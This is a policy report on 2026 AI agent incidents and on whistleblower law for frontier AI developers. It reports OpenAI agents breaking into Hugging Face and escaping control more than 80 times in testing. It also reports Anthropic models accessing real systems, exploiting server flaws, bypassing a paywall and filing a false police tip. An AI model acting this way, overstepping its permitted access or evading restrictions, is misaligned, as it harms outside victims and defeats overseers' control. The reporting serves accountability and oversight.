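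California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit relies on unfair competition law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers or interferes with the public at large. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state wants financial penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI works.

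California's suit against OpenAI is partly a case of pre-harm enforcement. Hugging Face had already been broken into, so the state did not have to show that OpenAI's agents could get into another company's systems. But much of the state's argument concerns worse events that have not happened. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the complaint raises the possibility of attacks on power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions.

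OpenAI acknowledges that its agents broke into Hugging Face, that it was testing them with reduced safeguards, and that one of its teams had seen signs of trouble in May. California also alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about how closely it supervised its experiments. The state has not yet proved these allegations in court.

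California says in its complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" at his press conference. The number is hard to interpret because the incidents could have ranged from minor ones, such as an agent visiting a website it was supposed to avoid, to serious intrusions. On July 28 OpenAI had said that it found "a small number of cases" in which its models used other people's accounts, and nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. The larger number does not show that this statement was false, because an agent can escape its limits without using anyone's account.

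California says it cannot assess the incidents itself because OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the state received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. If this is accurate, four months after the attack the state's lawyers knew roughly how many incidents there had been but not what had happened in most of them.

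OpenAI disputes this picture. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office to share information and would continue to do so. He also argued that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. In the statement Barmann quotes, he did not contest the figure of 80. Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents by then, which partly supports his second point. Incidents at other companies would not excuse OpenAI if its precautions were unreasonable, but they suggest that a regulator who investigates only the company with the most famous incident could miss similar problems elsewhere.

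In November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed a broader lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law that California used. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* asks for a court order rather than compensation. It claims that after the Hugging Face attack, reports emerged that several developers were investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. It cites newspaper and broadcast reports for the particular incidents it lists. The groups had no inside information about those incidents, but they may be able to obtain the companies' internal records through the court if the case goes ahead.

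### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic made its first disclosure on July 30, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that several models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The timing suggests that the OpenAI incident prompted Anthropic to review its tests, or at least to publish what it found.

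The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* shows how much material a developer may have to search. The scan found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. Only Anthropic had the transcripts, so no outsider could have done this search, and the public has to rely on Anthropic's word for the number of incidents and the thoroughness of the search.

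On October 9 Anthropic published a further report, on unintended actions by its models during tests and internal use. In the best-known case, which began on July 18, Anthropic had told one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, filled in the police department's tip form as if it were a possible witness, and submitted it. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

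Philadelphia police had received a fake murder tip from an Anthropic model but did not know what it was. The notification went to a spam folder, and nobody passed the tip on for investigation. Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which draws on a local television report. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says the criticism was about the two months Anthropic took to report it.

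For the first 72 days of that delay, Anthropic hadn't found the tip and didn't know it had anything to report. It then took 11 days to publish its findings, and a strict reporting deadline would have shortened only those 11 days. To shorten the rest, Anthropic would have had to check its logs sooner or monitor the tests as they ran. It seems to have accepted this, because it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

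Bot Mutiny also says that Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. About two weeks later, the press reported that Claude had bypassed a paywall to obtain vote count data from the state of Georgia. The private lawsuit also cites the Georgia incident.

Anthropic's review therefore uncovered an incident that the victim had not recognized and no journalist or watchdog had found. Although the false tip did little damage, its discovery shows that a developer can find incidents that leave almost no trace elsewhere by reviewing its own records. OpenAI's review also found such incidents. For example, its models had accessed and read two online accounts without changing anything.

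### Which route worked first?

| Incident | Who brought it to light | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, the victim | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| OpenAI agents' hijacking of a German-language wiki | Outside investigators, though OpenAI had apparently known for weeks | September 4 |
| OpenAI agent's access to an Australian health site | Unclear | September 23 |
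| OpenAI agents' activity on US government websites | Unclear | September 25 |
| Anthropic models' access to real systems in cybersecurity tests | Anthropic | July 30 |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police, July 18 | Anthropic | October 9 |

Outsiders revealed two of OpenAI's incidents, while Anthropic found its own by searching its records. Outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research became involved only after OpenAI's public disclosure, and OpenAI set the limits of what they studied. An internal OpenAI team saw warning signs before any other source produced information, but there is no public evidence that its observations reached a regulator before the attack.

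Official investigation came last. California opened its formal investigation only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had publicly said what to look for, and by its own account the state then struggled to get the details. It did obtain the figure of more than 80 incidents from OpenAI, and the public learned of that figure through the lawsuit.

No regulator is known to have learned of any of these incidents before the victim or the developer did. A regulator might have received a confidential warning that was never made public, and Bonta has not said exactly when "the start" of his office's involvement was. But Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it went to law enforcement, and OpenAI says it did not make the connection until July 20. Before then, an official could have known that OpenAI was responsible only by recognizing the agents independently or hearing from someone inside the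 company. In Philadelphia, a public authority had the evidence first, but it could not tell a false tip written by an AI model from ordinary spam.

Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, with specialists on hand and AI systems monitoring its network, and its business gave it a reason to publish what it found. A small library or a local hospital might have noticed only that its computers were behaving strangely. The known cases can't show how often intrusions go unrecognized, because they include only those that the victim or the developer noticed.

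## Which employees may tell a regulator what they know?

Anyone on the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet without permission in May 2026 could have called the California Attorney General. But American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so an employee thinking of calling a regulator needs to know whether a law protects them. That depends on their job, what they report and whom they tell.

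### California's two levels of protection

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code applies to every industry. It forbids employers from punishing employees for reporting a violation of state or federal law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). SB 53 is a state law, so any employee of a frontier developer may report violations of it.

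This covers a good deal of conduct that has not yet hurt anyone. For example, an employee may report that a large developer has broken its own safety framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees can for the first time correct a company's public claims about its safety framework, though only by telling the authorities.

Section 1102.5 does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. This is a serious gap in frontier AI, where developers write most of their own rules. California's *SB 53* (2025) partly fills it for any "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may also report that a catastrophic risk from their company's activities puts the public in "specific and substantial danger", even if those activities are legal.

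SB 53 doesn't list the jobs it covers. A narrow reading would include only a few specialists in catastrophic risk, while a broad one would add everyone working on information security, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide. An employee might therefore find out whether they were covered only after losing their job.

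A covered employee may report a lawful danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate. The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports but is not on this list. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) notes that it is also unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Neither level expressly protects an employee who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent.

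At both levels the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. They need some factual basis, but they don't have to prove it or turn out to be right. For example, an employee who sees a manager's message canceling a promised test would probably have reasonable cause, even if another team had run the test. A rumor probably would not be enough.

The standard is harder to meet for a catastrophic risk. The employee needs grounds to believe that a single incident could exceed the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI worries that people will stay silent because nobody can calculate such a risk with any confidence.

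Even a well-founded report of danger may not lead to action if the developer has broken no law. According to the same analysis, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases. The office could sue under older laws, as it did against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, but it would have to show that the conduct violated them.

### Reporting inside the company

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report dangers and violations anonymously within the company. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

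The quarterly rule makes it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them. It may also create records that an investigator could demand. But it is slow. If someone at OpenAI had used such a channel in late May, the directors might have heard before the July attack or not until weeks after it.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI warns that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry may therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them. The law does not expressly forbid a company from trying to find out who wrote a report, and in a small safety team the content may be enough to identify them.

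SB 53 requires the internal reporting process to be "reasonable" but doesn't specify who should run it. A company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. California law lets employees skip this process and go straight to the authorities. The Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline, though the law doesn't guarantee callers anonymity.

Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year and getting an acknowledgment. Remote workers must receive a notice too. An employee who has never heard of section 1102.5 may otherwise assume that a confidentiality agreement bars them from talking to a regulator.

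### What a company risks by retaliating

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the company's decision, though the report need not have been the only or main reason. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons without the report.

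This shift in the burden of proof helps employees because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. Suppose a safety researcher calls the Attorney General, and two weeks later the developer fires her, citing poor performance. If the court concludes from the timing and a few emails that the call contributed to the firing, the company will need strong evidence that it would have fired her anyway, such as bad reviews from before the call.

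The researcher can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, perhaps to get her job back. She only has to show reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The court must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other covered employees into silence. If the court grants the order, an appeal doesn't suspend it. If she wins the case, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

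The fixed penalty for retaliation under Section 1102.5 is small, at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, and it goes to the employee who suffered the retaliation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. If a large developer skips a promised test and then fires the person who reports it, the state can seek up to $1 million for the skipped test but only up to $10,000 for the firing.

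The $10,000 penalty applies to violations of section 1102.5, and SB 53's new chapter of the Labor Code sets no penalty of its own. A company could therefore argue that the penalty does not cover retaliation against someone who reported a danger that broke no law, although the Institute for Law & AI reads SB 53 as applying the Labor Code's existing remedies.

The larger threat to a company is a lawsuit for damages. Luskin criticizes SB 53 for not specifying back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and she expects this to cause more litigation over what an employee can recover. She adds that California courts already let people sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, and it is unclear how SB 53 affects such claims.

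### Four people who know about a skipped test

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help make a biological weapon. Managers skip the test to meet a deadline. Four people working in California find out: a safety researcher who was due to run the test, a sales engineer who demonstrates the model to customers, a self-employed contractor hired to find the model's weaknesses by attacking it, and an evaluator from an outside testing firm.

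Suppose instead that the framework never promised the test. Skipping the test breaks no law, but the model may be catastrophically dangerous. The table shows how California law would treat each person in the two cases.

| Person | The developer promised the test | The developer never promised the test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Protected for telling a government agency, a manager or a colleague who can investigate | Protected for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague who can investigate |
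| Sales engineer | Protected for telling the same people | Probably not protected |
| Contractor | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| Outside evaluator | Probably protected from their own employer, but not from the developer | Not protected |

The safety researcher is almost certainly a covered employee, so she has the strongest position. But the second case is difficult even for her, because she must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger, and the skipped test would have been the best evidence of one. She might have to rely on results from an earlier model or on what she has seen the current model do.

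The sales engineer's protection depends on whether the developer promised the test in its framework. He may not know about that promise, and if he doesn't, he would have no reason to think the company broke the law. He may also lack access to the anonymous channel, which SB 53 requires only for covered employees. If the developer never promised the test, he could still tell the safety researcher his concern and let her decide whether to report it.

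The contractor's legal protection may depend more on the form of his contract than on what he knows. California's whistleblower laws protect employees, which generally excludes the self-employed. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that someone working full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat him as an employee. A worker supplied by a staffing agency has a better argument, because section 1102.5 also applies to certain companies that use another firm's employees. AI developers often use contractors for this kind of testing, so the distinction between employees and contractors could affect many of the people who see a model's worst behavior.

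The evaluator is an employee of the testing firm, not of the developer. Section 1102.5 also covers reports about violations by companies other than a person's own employer, so the firm probably could not dismiss her for reporting the developer. But the section does not stop the developer from dropping the firm or refusing it access to the next model. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, say that lawmakers cut protections for outside evaluators from the bill at the last minute. They think a confidentiality agreement could even bar the evaluator from taking her concern to the developer's board.

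If the company in the first case were a smaller frontier developer, it would not violate the law just by breaking its promise, because only large developers must follow a framework. It would violate the law if it falsely told the public that it had run the test.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress would protect more people from retaliation. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. MeriTalk reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would lead a companion bill in the House.

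The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports of three kinds:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology
- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

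The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A person needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct fits one of these descriptions. They could report the conduct to the US Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to act. Like California's laws, the bill does not mention reports to the press.

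It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. The sales engineer and the contractor could therefore report the skipped test if they reasonably believed the developer was neglecting a substantial danger, even if it had never promised to run the test. But they could not rely only on a broken promise in an SB 53 framework, because that violates state law, not federal law.

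The evaluator's position would improve less. The bill would stop her own firm from punishing her, and it would protect her from the developer if the developer hired her directly. If the developer instead hired the firm and then canceled its contract, she might have no claim, because the bill protects individuals from whoever pays them for their work.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under the procedure and burden of proof that already apply to aviation whistleblowers. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. They would generally have to sue within six years of the retaliation and within three years of learning the relevant facts.

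A worker who won would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. For example, a researcher earning $500,000 a year who was out of work for two years, with no other income, would be owed $2 million in back pay alone, which would matter much more to a company than a $10,000 penalty.

The bill also says that no contract or company policy can take these rights away. The ban covers agreements that force a worker into arbitration, a private process that replaces a court, before seeking help under the bill. SB 53 permits such agreements, according to Luskin. Arbitration can keep a dispute out of public view, so other employees and regulators may never learn what the worker accused the company of doing.

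The bill has made little progress. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, shows no action since the Senate sent the bill to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions on May 15, 2025. Twenty-two groups have written to that committee to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

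It is less clear whether the frontier AI bills of November and December 2026 would protect employees. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. It describes evaluations, powers to block dangerous models and liability for developers, but does not discuss employee protections.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have let licensed outside assessors refer a developer's violations of its assessment rules to the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The sections on developers' reports and outside assessments do not give employees any similar protection.

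Even groups campaigning for strict regulation have treated whistleblower protections as secondary. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies told Senate leaders that these protections deserve Congress's attention, but left the protections out of their minimum demands, which included binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

### New York and the European Union

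The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no separate section on whistleblowers, so New York relies on its general whistleblower law. According to the San Francisco Public Press, that law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger does not have to involve breaking a law.

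The Institute for Law & AI says New York's law also covers contractors and can apply to significant harm to even one person. If the developer had never promised the test, the sales engineer and the contractor would therefore be better protected in New York than in California. At a developer with offices in both states, two employees in the same job could see the same danger, but only one could safely report it.

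The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers even more people, including contractors, shareholders and former staff. It also protects relatives whom an employer might punish for someone else's report. It protects people who disclose information publicly in some circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public. The AI Act applies the directive to reports that the Act has been violated, though each member state has its own version of the rules.

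The EU AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use it if they can't find an expert to talk to in the United States. They cite a survey of employees at frontier developers by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. None of the respondents had much confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns.

An insider in California who contacted EU regulators might get little protection at home. SB 53 does not list foreign authorities among the permitted recipients, and section 1102.5 covers violations of state and federal law, not European law. For most people at American developers, the EU channel may therefore be safer for anonymous tips than for reports under their own name.

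### Does SB 53 protect too few people and too few dangers?

Lawmakers reduced the range of people SB 53 protects shortly before passing it. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which traced the change to amendments made between September 2 and September 5, 2025. The California Legislature's analysis also lists the removal of contractors among the late changes. The governor's expert group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties.

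Critics also object to the high threshold for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told the newspaper that an employee would need "a crystal ball". The threshold excludes a risk of 49 deaths, a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents, and the risk that a person would use a model to carry out a huge cyberattack. By comparison, workers in the aviation, car and rail industries can report any safety hazard, according to the newspaper.

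SB 53 protects some employees who speak up before harm occurs, contrary to the newspaper's claim. Covered employees may report a foreseeable catastrophic risk that has hurt nobody, and any employee may report a broken promise. The problem is that many serious dangers are too small, too uncertain or of the wrong kind to qualify. When warning signs appeared at OpenAI in May 2026, for example, a covered employee would have needed grounds to believe that the agents' behavior could lead to a catastrophe, unless OpenAI had broken its framework or another law. The attack that followed did not physically hurt anyone.

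One defense of SB 53 is that it protects the employees who know most. The Institute for Law & AI, though critical of the law in other ways, agrees that employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are likely to make better-informed reports. This matters to a small office with little technical knowledge. When Ganz and Koch wrote about the law, the Attorney General's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert, and too many vague warnings could have overwhelmed that person.

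Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies. He said his group had tried to balance public safety against developers' fears of losing trade secrets or being "dragged in public or in private". Under a wider law, developers would also have to send more notices, check more contracts and defend more dismissals in court.

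These concerns are reasonable, but they do not justify all of the limits. A contractor who spends months attacking a model may know more about its dangers than most covered employees, so the argument from expertise supports protecting him. The argument about publicity is weaker when the report goes to the Attorney General, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. Every employee can already report violations of law, so developers already face many possible whistleblowers.

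The stronger reason for caution is that if any employee could report any danger that breaks no law, officials would have to sort serious warnings from ordinary disagreements about how careful a company should be. New York allows such reports in every industry, but only if the danger is "substantial and specific." California could use the same wording for AI, without the 50-person minimum, and still limit such reports to people with direct knowledge of the risk, including contractors and evaluators.

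Ganz and Koch raise a different objection to SB 53, which asks developers for summaries of their risk assessments but does not make them report each specific danger they discover. They argue that the law therefore leaves the heaviest responsibility with employees, who may lose their careers by speaking. Better whistleblower protections would reduce that risk, but requiring companies to report serious dangers would mean that fewer employees had to take it.

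### Why confidentiality agreements still matter

Under SB 53, a confidentiality agreement should not prevent the safety researcher from calling the Attorney General. But these agreements can still keep a regulator from learning of a danger.

Confidentiality agreements can bind people whom whistleblower law does not protect. A contractor or an evaluator may have signed a stricter agreement than a safety researcher, with no whistleblower law to override it. A court might refuse to enforce such an agreement against someone who warned the authorities of a grave danger, but that person would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

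Ordinary employees have weaker protection than covered ones. Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents a report, but unlike SB 53's rules for covered employees, it does not mention contracts. It also makes an exception for trade secrets. If the sales engineer gave the Attorney General an internal test schedule, the company might say it had punished him for revealing a secret, not for reporting a violation. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from being sued for confidentially revealing a trade secret to officials when reporting a suspected violation of the law, but it does not protect their jobs.

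An agreement can also prevent the conversations that usually come before a report. An employee who is unsure whether a danger is serious might want to ask a former colleague, an academic or a journalist. None of these people is a permitted recipient, so a company may be able to punish the employee for asking. The employee then has to decide alone whether the evidence amounts to reasonable cause.

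Fear of losing company shares, which may make up much of an AI researcher's wealth, can make employees more cautious still. A former OpenAI employee told a Senate committee in 2024 that some departing staff could once keep their shares only if they promised not to criticize the company. SB 53 has no specific rule against taking back an employee's shares. A covered employee could argue that doing so is retaliation, but would have to win that argument in court.

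Finally, an agreement can silence people even where it has no legal force. Someone who reads a broad ban on disclosure may not know that the law makes an exception, and may not want to ask the company's lawyers. The Senate Judiciary Committee cites this chilling effect as a reason for Grassley's bill. A developer could easily include a clear statement in the agreement that the signer may always report dangers and violations to the authorities. SB 53 requires a notice of rights for covered employees, but it does not require that statement in the contract.

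## Do employees speak up in practice?

AI company employees have spoken up many times, but mostly to the public, lawmakers and outside researchers. No publicly known enforcement action against a frontier developer began with an employee telling a regulator about a dangerous model. Some employees may have reported in confidence, and California won't publish its first count of such reports until 2027 at the earliest.

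### What changed after 2024

In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The promise would have ruled out even criticism based on public facts (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologized and said it would not enforce the agreements.

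In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared came from legal activities. They asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that about half of them signed anonymously.

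The next month, insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements with staff. The agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* OpenAI replied that it had never tried to stop such disclosures, and it published its whistleblowing policy in October. The employees' complaint defended their right to report dangers but did not report a specific danger.

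Insiders have approached public officials since then. Senator Grassley said in 2025 that AI whistleblowers had come to him wanting to expose wrongdoing, though the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) gave no details. Fortune reported that, the same year, former OpenAI employees raised objections to the company's restructuring with California's Attorney General. They had a clear reason to go to him because OpenAI needed his approval, whereas an employee worried about a dangerous model usually has no such decision to influence.

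### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, one of the two outside groups that studied it. Wang was a program manager. The fullest account is Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

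In three statements in October, OpenAI described the alleged misconduct without identifying the information or the policies involved. On October 1 it said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. A week later, a spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). On October 9 the company called the researchers' alleged conduct a "significant breach of trust".

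The researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each also posted an account of what happened on X.

Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, he believed he was following OpenAI's policies and norms, and the company was still developing some of those policies during the investigation.

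Balesni had been working on a commitment by several AI companies to keep their models' reasoning understandable so that people can monitor it. According to Koch, Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. The researchers wrote that executives and board members had supported this work, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

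Wang said OpenAI fired her for looking at an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting. She said she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking to The Information, a news site that on September 1 had reported concerns that OpenAI's newest model would be hard to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

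OpenAI denied firing the three employees for raising safety concerns. In an internal memo, one of its research leaders praised their work and said the company always encouraged staff to speak out. Bot Mutiny notes that all three had posted on X in September, either calling on developers to slow down or warning about safety. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't show why OpenAI fired them.

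Both sides could be partly right. Korbak may have told METR more than OpenAI allowed while believing that this was his job, especially if the rules were changing. Wang agrees that she opened an email she shouldn't have seen, so her dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI had good reason to fire someone who quickly admitted a mistake. To judge either case, an outsider would need OpenAI's written policies, the messages the researchers sent, and examples of how it had treated similar lapses by other staff. Bot Mutiny found no outside review of either side's account.

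Koch thinks the dismissals contradict OpenAI's public promises. Two days earlier, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a voluntary White House accord in which developers agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The criticism is fair if Korbak shared only what METR needed for its work, but weaker if he broke a reasonable limit on what he could share, because a company can work with evaluators and still control which secrets they receive.

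The dismissals may make it harder for outsiders to learn about dangers, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Evaluators rely on employees to explain records and tell them where to look, and employees who fear for their jobs may answer only the exact question they are asked. The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what auditors could see. OpenAI told staff that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included embedding outside auditors in the company.

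The dismissals also came days after California served its subpoena over the Hugging Face attack. The state can still question Korbak and Balesni, who would be useful witnesses, but colleagues with similar knowledge may now be less willing to volunteer it.

### Would whistleblower law have covered them?

Korbak and Balesni say they lost their jobs because of conversations that whistleblower law probably didn't protect. METR is a private nonprofit, and neither California law nor Grassley's bill protects reports to outside evaluators. Wang describes an accident with email, not a report of any danger or violation.

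The researchers might have a claim if they had also reported a danger or a violation to someone with authority inside OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees under SB 53, given their work, though Wang's status is less certain. If Balesni had warned a manager that a particular model could hide its plans from the company's monitoring, and had good grounds to think this could lead to a catastrophe, SB 53 would have protected that warning.

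The published accounts describe something more general than a report of a specific danger. Balesni argued that companies should keep their models easy to monitor, which is policy advice. The posts on X probably would not qualify either, because they were public statements. Nothing in the accounts suggests that any of the three had gone to a regulator.

Grassley's bill would make it easier to protect employees who raise warnings inside the company, since it sets no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of getting the protections to a vote. Neither version would help an employee whose only disclosure was to METR.

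Lawmakers could close this gap by protecting good-faith disclosures to any evaluator the developer has hired or invited in. Developers would reasonably object that an employee could then hand over trade secrets unrelated to safety. The law could therefore protect only information about serious risks, given to evaluators who have agreed to keep it confidential. Such a law would have made OpenAI explain more precisely what Korbak did wrong.

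Even if an employee tells the right person, they may be fired and unable to prove why. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that this discourages her former coworkers from speaking up.

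### Resigning in public

Some employees have resigned and published their reasons. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic left within about a week of each other in February 2026 and warned publicly of the risks. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. He had spent three years at the two companies working on the stage of training in which a model first learns from a huge body of data.

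Coxon's resignation had an unusually large political effect. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), his letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views on AI to support the same legislation. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of the New York City Council then asked him to testify at a hearing on a package of AI bills.

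Public resignations can help change the law, but they seldom give a regulator a case to bring. People who resign publicly usually don't say which promise the company broke or which records would prove it, because publishing such details could break a confidentiality agreement. They also can no longer see what the company does next.

A person who believes the whole industry is moving too fast has little reason to call an enforcement office, because the conduct that worries them is mostly legal and only legislators can change that. But an employee who has seen a specific violation could report it to the Attorney General and then resign publicly over the wider danger. An investigator could also ask people who have resigned what they know.

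### Do staff know and trust their reporting channels?

Many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's system for reporting concerns, according to interviews described in *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). One insider felt uncomfortable even asking how the system worked. Others suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. Interviews like these can explain why people stay silent, but they don't show how common each reason is.

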